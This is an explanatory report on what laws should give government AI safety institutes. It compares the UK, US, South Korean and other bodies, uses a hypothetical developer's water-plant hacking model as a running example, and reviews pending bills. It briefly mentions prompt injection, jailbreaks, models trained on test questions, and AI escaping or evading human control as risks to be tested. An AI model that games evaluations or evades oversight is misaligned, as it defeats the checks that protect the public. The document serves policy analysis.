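# What a government AI safety institute should do by law: information gathering, policy development and assurance

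## What the three functions are and which bodies carry them now

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or escaping human control. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. Canada, Australia and other governments in Europe and Asia followed with their own institutes, some of which have other names. The institutes mainly study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of these models.

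Most of the institutes were set up by a minister or a president. No legislature has defined their duties, and they see a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. But South Korea has now written its institute into law, a bill in the US Congress would do the same for the American one, and a committee of British MPs wants legislation too. What such a law should contain depends on which jobs the institute is to do.

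The law could give an AI safety institute three functions. Information gathering means obtaining facts about AI systems and their developers, by agreement or legal compulsion. Policy development means turning those facts into advice, standards, codes and rules. Assurance means checking whether a developer or system meets a standard, and acting when it does not. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluations can serve any of the three functions, so knowing that an institute tests models is not enough to tell which function it is performing.

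### One case, from report to penalty

Suppose a developer called Harrow is two months from releasing a new model. Its engineers discover that the model, working unsupervised overnight, can break into the kind of software that controls water-treatment plants.

Information gathering starts when somebody outside the company learns of this. Harrow may tell the institute because it has signed an agreement to share such findings, or because it wants help. A reporting law would require it to. To check the company's account, the institute seeks pre-deployment access (access for outside testers before release), including to a version with the safeguards switched off, and runs the attack itself on a simulated plant. It also wants to know whether rivals' models have the same ability. If cooperation is voluntary, Harrow can allow a week of testing but refuse a month, and its rivals can decline to answer.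 An institute with legal powers could serve a notice on all of them and seek a penalty for refusal.

If the tests confirm the finding, somebody must decide what a developer with such a model ought to do. This is policy development. A standard might require that any model that completes more than two of ten simulated plant attacks stay off the market until its safeguards have held for forty hours against a skilled team trying to break them. Engineers can settle much of this, such as whether the simulated plants resemble real ones and whether forty hours is long enough to expose the usual ways around the safeguards. The threshold of two in ten is harder to set because it also depends on how much risk the public should bear, which engineers have no special claim to decide. The finished text could be published advice, an industry standard, a code of practice or a binding rule.

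The third function is assurance. An inspector reads Harrow's records and repeats the forty-hour trial, and the safeguards fail after six hours. If the standard is voluntary, the inspector can do little more than write a critical report. If it is binding, the matter goes to a regulator, a public body that can make or apply binding rules and penalise breaches. The regulator can order repairs, fine the company or delay the release. If the law allows it, the state can go further and issue an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent grave risk. The same body need not do both the checking and the enforcement. For example, a private auditor could run the forty-hour trial, but only the state could impose the fine.

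The simulated attack may matter at every stage, but its results have to be more rigorous at later ones. A rough result is good enough to warn a minister, but one that keeps a valuable product off the market has to survive cross-examination by the company's lawyers. Harrow's engineers may also hesitate to call someone who can fine them. Much of the disagreement over institutional design starts from these two observations.

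The British MPs' report, *Guardrails for Growth*, proposes splitting the work three ways, according to a summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the requirements. In Harrow's case, a minister would be responsible for the "two in ten", the institute would build the simulated plant, and the regulator would send the inspector.

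### What a statute can add

A government can quickly set up a technical unit inside a ministry, using money and staff it already controls, but the next minister can shrink, redirect or close it. A body has a statutory footing when legislation establishes it and sets its duties and powers. This can change the body's position in six respects.

In a country under the rule of law, officials generally cannot make a private company open its files without legislation. The executive can set up and staff a laboratory by its own decision, but that decision alone cannot create a right to enter Harrow's offices. The MPs listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. They also found that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent.

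Duties, by contrast, bind the body itself. A law might oblige an institute to test every model above a compute threshold (a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies), or to warn ministers within days of a serious finding. If the law says the institute "must" test, rather than "may" test, the institute cannot stop without explaining itself, possibly to a court.

An Act gives an institute permanence because only the legislature can repeal an Act. Funding is less certain, since legislatures commonly vote budgets year by year and a statute can authorise spending without guaranteeing it. A body without a statute can also be well funded. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British government announced in October 2026 that it would invest an additional £120 million in its non-statutory institute. A later budget could just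 as easily withdraw the money, as it could for many statutory bodies.

A statute can protect the institute's independence by fixing the director's term, limiting the grounds for dismissal and making the institute an arm's-length body, which a ministry funds but does not direct day to day. This matters most when a finding is unwelcome, for instance when the government is seeking investment from a company whose model has just failed a test. In place of ministerial control, the law can make the institute accountable to the legislature by requiring an annual report, hearings and audits. It also gives courts a written purpose against which to judge the institute's actions, and it can make it an offence for officials to leak developers' secrets.

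Legislation takes time, and definitions written for one year's models may fit the next year's badly. A statute can also include some of the six and omit the rest, as South Korea's does.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. Setting up the institute took about seven months from the first announcement and needed no Act of Parliament.

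*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tasked the institute with evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information "on a voluntary basis". The institute was "not a regulator" and would not "determine government regulation". It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Of the three functions, the department gave it information gathering and a supporting part in policy development, but not assurance.

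Others followed within months. The United States announced its institute in the same November. According to Araujo and colleagues, it had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024, while Britain's had roughly £100 million and dozens of researchers. Japan set one up in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. The EU launched its AI Office early that year to apply the EU AI Act, which is a much wider job. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, and Canada funded a new institute with C$50 million. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and was described at the opening as "not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

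In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a specific mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues distinguished three core functions around safety evaluations, which were central to the institutes' work. Research covered the testing itself, the science behind it and efforts to build up the field. Standards meant guidelines and protocols to influence what companies and governments do, from light-touch procedures in Japan and the US to the EU AI Office's standards, which feed into regulation. Cooperation meant connecting government, industry and society, and connecting countries with each other.

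That scheme describes what the bodies did, but only loosely matches the functions a legislator has to assign. Research is mostly information gathering, standards belong to policy development, and cooperation is a way of doing both. The scheme has no heading for assurance, which is accurate for institutes that could not act on a failed test. The paper also recorded three lasting criticisms: that the institutes specialised too narrowly, that they might duplicate existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality.

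The taxonomy is now two years old and is best read as history. The British and American bodies both changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute. Australia has joined the group with its own AI Safety Institute. The institute's *About us* page describes it as a part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that analyses and tests new models, supports regulators and other agencies, and works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. Japan now has a general AI law, but it does little for the legal position of Japan's institute. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), the act on promoting AI research and use, has chapters on general provisions, basic measures, a national plan and a strategy headquarters, but none on the institute or on penalties.

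The institutes' international network has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes". Its members run joint tests. Australia has taken part in exercises on how countries test foundation models, how AI systems perform across languages, and what risks AI agents pose through data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. This work helps countries agree on what a test result means, but each country's own law determines what its government may then require of a developer.

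Political pressure has since grown. The Straits Times linked the new British money to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which increased demands for regulation. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that Britain still had no general AI law in autumn 2026 and that the government bill many had expected had not appeared. In October ministers said they were "examining stronger legal protections" (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), which commits them to very little.

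### South Korea's statutory institute

South Korea offers the clearest test of what a statute does for a first-wave institute, because its institute predates the law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the Framework Act, in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

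Article 12 of the Act is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the English list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which includes the amendments of 20 January 2026. Accounts differ on whether the Act itself establishes the institute. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the introduction to an English translation from Georgetown University, describes the law as establishing it. A more detailed summary, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025) from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, says the science minister "may establish" it. If that rendering is right, the Act does not require an institute, and a future minister would have some freedom to let it decline.

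The Portal lists six tasks:

1. defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
2. policy research on AI safety;
3. studying standards and methods for assessing safety;
4. research on safety technology and standardisation;
5. international exchange and cooperation;
6. support for the safe operation of AI systems.

The government may fund this work but, again, is not obliged to. The institute's description of its activities fits the list. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* covers the classification of risks that need managing at national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, along with an evaluation framework and testing. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* adds policy research, consulting and work with a subcommittee of the presidential AI committee. So the statute covers information gathering and policy development but not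 assurance.

The compulsory powers in the Act belong to the minister. Developers whose systems exceed a computation threshold set by presidential decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. If the minister suspects a violation or receives a complaint, the minister can demand documents and send officials to a company's premises. If they confirm the violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. Ignoring the order can bring an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (around US$20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine, and reports that the ministry indicated a one-year grace period before it imposes any fines. Officials who leak companies'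 secrets face a heavier penalty of up to three years in prison.

If Harrow's discovery had happened in Seoul, the company's risk assessment would go to the ministry. The institute could study the model and advise on a standard, but according to the Portal it would have no right of its own to demand the model, and any order would be in the minister's name. The functions are divided but hardly independent. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* points out that the same minister enforces the Act and is responsible for running the institute. Of the six things a statute can add, Korea's institute has clearly gained a legal mandate and, through it, some permanence. Its money and independence still depend on the ministry.

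ITIF, a US think tank that dislikes much of the Act's regulatory chapter, has proposed enlarging the institute's role. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate systems after deployment, track failures and publish its findings. These evaluations would replace the computation threshold as the basis for oversight.

In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counts nine bills that Korean legislators filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend the AI Basic Act. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. All nine were pending in August. In *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 김 (2026) reported in November that the national AI strategy committee had decided to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing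 new ones. Defence and security, which the Act excludes, are to get separate legislation.

### Eight jurisdictions compared

The American, European, Canadian and Singaporean entries below show the position in October 2024, apart from the note of the American institute's new name.

| Jurisdiction and body | Legal basis | Functions | Can it compel? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Government decision, 2023 | Information gathering by agreement; advice on policy; no assurance | No | DSIT; Society for Computers & Law |
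| US: AI Safety Institute (renamed 2025) | Government decision, 2023 | Information gathering through evaluations; standards work; no assurance | No | Araujo and colleagues |
| EU: AI Office | Launched in 2024 to apply the EU AI Act | All three | Yes, as a regulator | Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024; no chapter in the 2025 AI law | Information gathering through evaluations; standards work; no assurance | No | Araujo and colleagues; Government of Japan |
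| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Risk analysis and evaluation; policy research and standards work; no enforcement | No; the science minister can | Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | Evaluations planned; little public detail | No power reported | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Existing body, given the role in 2024 | Research | No power reported | Araujo and colleagues |
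| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Part of a government department | Testing and monitoring; advice to regulators and agencies; no enforcement | No power listed | Australia’s AI Safety Institute |

A legal basis does not necessarily give an institute legal power. Korea's institute is provided for in an Act, but it has no more power to compel than Britain's, which has no statutory basis. Only the EU body carries all three functions, and it is a regulator that also does an institute's work.

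### Four models and five disputes

There are four competing models for who should carry out assurance. In the first, a statute makes the institute permanent and gives it a mandate, but it remains a scientific body without regulatory powers. In the second, a single public body does both the testing and the enforcement, much as in the EU. In the third, which the British MPs favour, the institute stays separate from a new regulator and passes evidence to it. In the fourth, independent verification organizations do much of the checking. These are private bodies that a government licenses or registers to assess developers, and officials supervise them.

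Their supporters disagree on five questions. Does voluntary access give a government enough information, or do companies hold back what matters most? Should the institute, the regulator, established standards bodies or the industry write the standards? What can governments learn about AI from other industries, where they have combined safety functions or delegated them? Can tests on a model support a decision that it is safe, given that the British institute declined from the outset to make that judgement? And when should a government act on a danger like Harrow's if the evidence is unsettled and the release is two months away?

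## The case for a scientific institute without regulatory powers

Supporters of the first model want a statute that gives the institute duties, staff and a budget but keeps it a scientific body without regulatory powers. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored bills of this kind. Authors at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School want the British institute to become an arm's-length scientific body. Under Australian proposals, an institute would support existing regulators.

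### Why leave out enforcement

The morning after Harrow's engineers discover the overnight attack, they do not yet know whether it works outside their own test machines. If the institute can fine the company, Harrow's lawyers will probably review any message first and send little more than the law requires. If the institute has no such power, an engineer can call a specialist there, describe a half-understood result and ask for help. Reporting laws are poorly suited to such early, ambiguous signs, because legislators have to define in advance what a company must report, and a company can honestly conclude that a puzzling test result falls short of the definition.

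The institute can also offer developers better tests in exchange for seeing their models before release. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states' hacking methods, and a developer cannot test its model properly against threats it is not allowed to know about. The House Science Committee's page for an earlier bill to establish such a centre, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the bill's endorsers, alongside campaign groups such as the Center for AI Policy. But a company might support a body without powers because it intends to be frank with it or because it would have nothing to fear from it, and only the record of what companies have handed over can show which.

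A scientific institute may also find it easier than a regulator to recruit staff. Developers want to hire most of the people best able to find dangerous abilities in new models. An institute can offer these people unreleased models to study and papers to publish, whereas a regulator would have them assemble case files and defend them against company lawyers. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. His testimony confirms that pay is a problem, but it does not show whether scientists would avoid working for a regulator.

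The American centre suggests that freedom from enforcement work is not enough to keep staff. It has never had regulatory powers, yet it has lost staff and went through two directors in 2026. One was fired within days of being hired and the other was gone after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

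One argument for withholding regulatory powers is that tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without human prompting, are not yet good enough to write into law. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after making a huge mistake along the way. If a legislature had written that check into law, developers would have built their compliance around it, and officials would have had to accept the results until somebody amended the rule. A laboratory can drop a bad test in a week, so on this view the institute should try out tests and turn the good ones into voluntary standards before anyone makes them compulsory. The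 drawback is that developers go on releasing agents in the meantime, and the lack of a good test is no evidence that the agents are safe.

### The bills in Congress

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The main House bill would rename it again. It has always been part of the Commerce Department, which houses it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

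Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would formally establish the centre at NIST to develop voluntary guidelines and standards with companies and federal agencies, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The centre would produce performance benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards. The rest of the bill is more about research policy: testbeds at the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and a coalition with allies on standards. A text of the bill on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, also has a section widening the authority to hire technical experts.

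Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules for the largest developers went into the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers. The centre has its own bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four co-sponsors, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

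The 2024 bill aimed for American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The long title of the 2026 bill still mentions evaluation but omits those three terms.

### H.R. 9363 clause by clause

The House Science Committee worked from a substitute text that Obernolte offered to replace the whole of the introduced bill. This text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST within 60 days of enactment, and to appoint a director within three months. The secretary must establish the centre, whereas South Korea's minister, on one reading of the Korean Act, may choose whether to establish an institute. But the text gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. It also allows the secretary to study whether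 the centre should become a separate agency and whether it needs further authority.

Most of the director's duties are information gathering. The director must evaluate and improve protection against a list of attacks on AI systems, including tampering with a model, hiding hostile instructions in material it processes (prompt injection) and writing prompts that get around its safeguards (jailbreaks). The director must also evaluate systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", and compare the two sides' capabilities. The centre does not always need a developer's help for this, since it can download and test any model that a Chinese company has published.

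On policy development, the centre would help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would also assess whether developers are adopting them and what is stopping those that are not. Assessing adoption comes close to assurance, but a developer that ignored a standard would face no consequence.

**Voluntary agreements.** The centre would need the developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased American model. The director must set up a process for developers to agree to classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The text doesn't set minimum terms for these agreements, such as how many weeks of access the centre gets or whether it can see a version with the safeguards off.

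Most of these duties concern "covered" AI systems, a term the centre itself would largely define. Within 180 days it must publish a definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The definition must identify the characteristics and capabilities that make a system matter to national or economic security, and the centre's director can update it at will. Congress would therefore avoid fixing a compute threshold that might soon be out of date. In a regulatory law, this would be a formidable power, because the definition would determine who had to obey. Here it mainly determines what the centre studies and whose information the law protects, so a poor first attempt would do little damage, and a later regulator could reuse whatever worked.

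The director would take part in any White House process that coordinates agencies on AI policy, and could send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This is the strongest means of influence in the bill. If Harrow had told the centre about the water-plant attack, the president's security advisers could have read the director's warning the same day.

**Publication and confidentiality.** The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information that a developer provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could not make it public without the developer's consent. The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information".

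The bill denies the director any authority to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents this as a merit because it preserves NIST's non-regulatory role. This provision stops the centre from regulating, while the separate ban on using information stops anyone else from basing regulation on what a company has told the centre.

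Each year the secretary would report to one committee in each chamber on the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that could affect security. The bill authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, and the section expires five years after enactment. If the bill becomes law before October 2027, it would expire during fiscal 2032, the last year of authorised funding.

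### What the committee changed, and where the bill stands

The committee adopted the substitute and three amendments by voice vote in late June 2026, then approved the bill 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Democrats proposed all three amendments, each titled *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. Foster's (2026) adds the testing of AI agents, including those outside the "covered" definition, to the subjects for voluntary standards. Foushee's (2026) adds testing that helps people understand and explain what a system does. Whitesides's (2026) adds autonomous AI research and development to the risks that the voluntary evaluations cover, but only where "practicable and appropriate". It also has the centre track how far AI systems can contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

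The version the committee approved therefore lists more subjects than the substitute but keeps the same powers, confidentiality rules, budget and lifespan. Members withdrew four other amendments. One would have added child safety assessments, another concerned appropriations and the reimbursement of loans, and two from Obernolte concerned the centre's budget and hiring.

By 17 September the House had not voted on any of the bills in the package. Obernolte said then that Congress could combine them into a single bill for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. In late November he still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

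Democrats will control both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. H.R. 9363 looks less likely to be affected by the change of majority, because it has a Democratic co-sponsor and nobody on the committee voted against it. Its more immediate problem is that little time is left to pass it in this Congress.

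### Money and staff

Congress's fiscal 2026 spending package allowed the centre up to $10 million and set aside at least $55 million for NIST's existing work on AI measurement (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for six years, which on that comparison would bring the centre to about a quarter of the British budget. The six-year total of $120 million is less than the extra £120 million that Britain has promised its institute.

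Hardly anyone in the dispute defends the lower figure. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year. His draft with Trahan would have authorised that amount for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

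The $20 million figure stayed in the bill for tactical reasons. Obernolte's (2026) one-line amendment would have raised it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Babin wanted to settle the number without endangering the bill's progress. The figure would not bind appropriators, who funded the centre for 2026 without an authorising statute.

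The limit on specialist hiring may matter more. The bill would let the secretary bypass ordinary federal pay rules for no more than 15 technical experts. None could earn more than the vice president, whose salary is under $300,000, so all 15 would cost less than $5 million a year. A budget of $100 million would pay for computing power, contractors and staff on ordinary pay, but the secretary could not use this clause to hire a sixteenth expert at the special rate. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and withdrew that too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. The cap weakens the case for a laboratory if that case rests on attracting scientists whom an inspectorate cannot.

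### Would it only make a voluntary scheme permanent?

Some members of Congress think the centre's approach is too weak for the danger. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. In most cases a developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. H.R. 9363 could leave things worse than they are now, because Harrow can already refuse to cooperate, and once Congress has passed a law that keeps testing voluntary, its members can say they have dealt with AI testing.

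The sunset clause partly addresses this. Congress would have to reconsider the arrangement after five years, drawing on annual reports and perhaps the secretary's study of further powers. But the centre could close if Congress was too busy with something else to renew it.

Defenders can also point to the centre's experience without a statute. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Its officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that political pressure could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

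H.R. 9363 would have made the centre only slightly more independent. It would have guaranteed the centre's existence, a formal route to the White House and an annual report to Congress. But publication would have remained optional, the secretary could still have dismissed the director, and informal reporting could have continued. To put the centre at arm's length, a bill would need to give the director a fixed term and make publication a duty.

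Even with a statute, the centre might have little to test. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review, but it told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop the classified tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told the Associated Press that the government evaluators' mission is unclear if companies are also encouraged to test their own models or hire outsiders.

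A better reply to the objection is that another part of government can handle enforcement. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without needing the centre to have any regulatory power. The controls were a poor example of enforcement. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know their legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded them by the end of the month. But the episode shows that a scientific institute need not be the government's only means of acting. Its job would be to make sure that whoever acts has good evidence.

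The ban on using information undermines that reply. Suppose Harrow gives the centre its logs under a voluntary agreement. The director could warn the National Security Council, but no agency could use the logs to restrict the model. The ban covers information "shared with or provided to" the director, and a court would have to decide whether that includes the results of the centre's own tests on Harrow's model. If it does, Harrow could also block publication of those results. A company with bad news might even have a reason to tell the centre first, so that it could later argue that regulators may not use what it disclosed.

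Without the ban, state prosecutors or federal regulators could use whatever a developer volunteered, so its lawyers would advise it to volunteer nothing. Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, takes a similar approach, also used in aviation. It would create a board with no regulatory powers to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

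But protecting a company from punishment for what it admits is different from stopping the government from acting on the danger. Congress could bar fines based on volunteered information and still let a regulator use that information to delay Harrow's release. Harrow would have somewhat less reason to call, since a delay is expensive too, but the call would do more to protect the people who drink the water. An institute can be scientific without the broader ban. Australia's institute has no enforcement powers either, and supporting regulators is part of its job.

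## The case for one body that tests and enforces

Suppose Harrow's safeguards fail after six hours of testing and the company decides to release the model anyway. An institute without enforcement powers can only publish a warning or call a minister. Supporters of a single body want the institute that ran the test to be able to stop the release. They argue that a test gives the public no assurance if nobody can act on a bad result, and that experts are too scarce to staff both a laboratory and a separate regulator.

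### Why join testing to enforcement

*Safety first?* (2024), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies technology and society, compares voluntary AI testing to a system in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. Real drug regulators can refuse approval, so companies have to produce the evidence regulators ask for. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme can decide which version of a model to hand over and how much of it the testers see. In May 2024 the think tank reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give Britain's AI safety institute early access to their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing its training data.

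AISI, the British institute, describes its tests as giving governments an empirical basis for deciding whether to intervene. But Britain has no general AI law, so a minister who received a damning report on Harrow's model would have few powers to act on it.

The argument about scarce expertise goes back to *A New National Purpose* (2023), a joint report by former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague. They observed that few people knew how to build advanced AI, and that most of them worked in private laboratories. The government's advisers had not recognised the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. Blair and Hague also expected controlling AI to remain an unsolved research problem, so regulators would need to work unusually closely with researchers.

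If Britain has only thirty people who can build and run Harrow's simulated plant, splitting them between two bodies could leave the regulator with inspectors who cannot judge whether an excuse is valid. A single body would also be quicker, because the team that watched the safeguards fail would already know which repairs to demand. A separate regulator would first have to learn what went wrong.

Some of these arguments for a single body are stronger than others. A separate regulator with a duty to act on the institute's findings could also respond to a bad result, so the case for a merger depends mainly on the shortage of experts. That case would weaken if governments could recruit more of them.

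### How far the proposals go

The Ada Lovelace Institute would stop short of a full merger and give both the British institute and sector regulators the power to block unsafe models and products, and to demand models, training data and documentation. It includes sector regulators because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. It put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year and suggested that the industry might have to pay fees or levies towards it.

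The same paper argues that current tests cannot show whether a model is safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions, and a small change after testing can undo its safeguards. An official who relied on such tests could block a harmless model and pass a dangerous one. The think tank replies that the power to refuse approval would push developers and testers towards better methods. That may be true over several years, but it would not help an official with a doubtful test result for a model due for release next month.

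Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research and test safe AI and become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The proposal would put scientists at the centre of regulatory decisions, but it leaves open whether they would sign orders themselves or advise an official who did. The Tony Blair Institute was later more cautious, warning in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that geopolitics complicates enforcement, as does the fact that developers know more about their models than governments do.

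The campaign group ControlAI goes much further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the British institute into a regulator with three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for any developer that wants to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second;
- an application licence for developers that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its abilities.

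A data centre at the second limit would have to run continuously for more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The regulator would therefore supervise many sites that could not train a frontier model alone, which would make it harder to split a large training run among small facilities. A security board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down.

Under this scheme Harrow would have needed a licence before it began training, so the regulator would have known about the model long before the overnight attack. ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would cover a model that a developer uses to write training code for its next one.

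ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would instead use the criminal law. It would give the monitoring and rule-making powers to the Secretary of State. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one able to overpower or evade the armed forces, police, intelligence services and government. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

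The bill would affect Harrow well before it built anything of that kind. The bill treats four abilities as signs of approaching superintelligence, including the ability to break into computer systems independently. If Harrow's work had materially improved that ability, a court would presume a substantial risk that the company was helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that its staff had ignored the risk or failed to consider it properly. The MP Alex Sobel was about to present the bill when *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in September that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

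In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. The department already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. Any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

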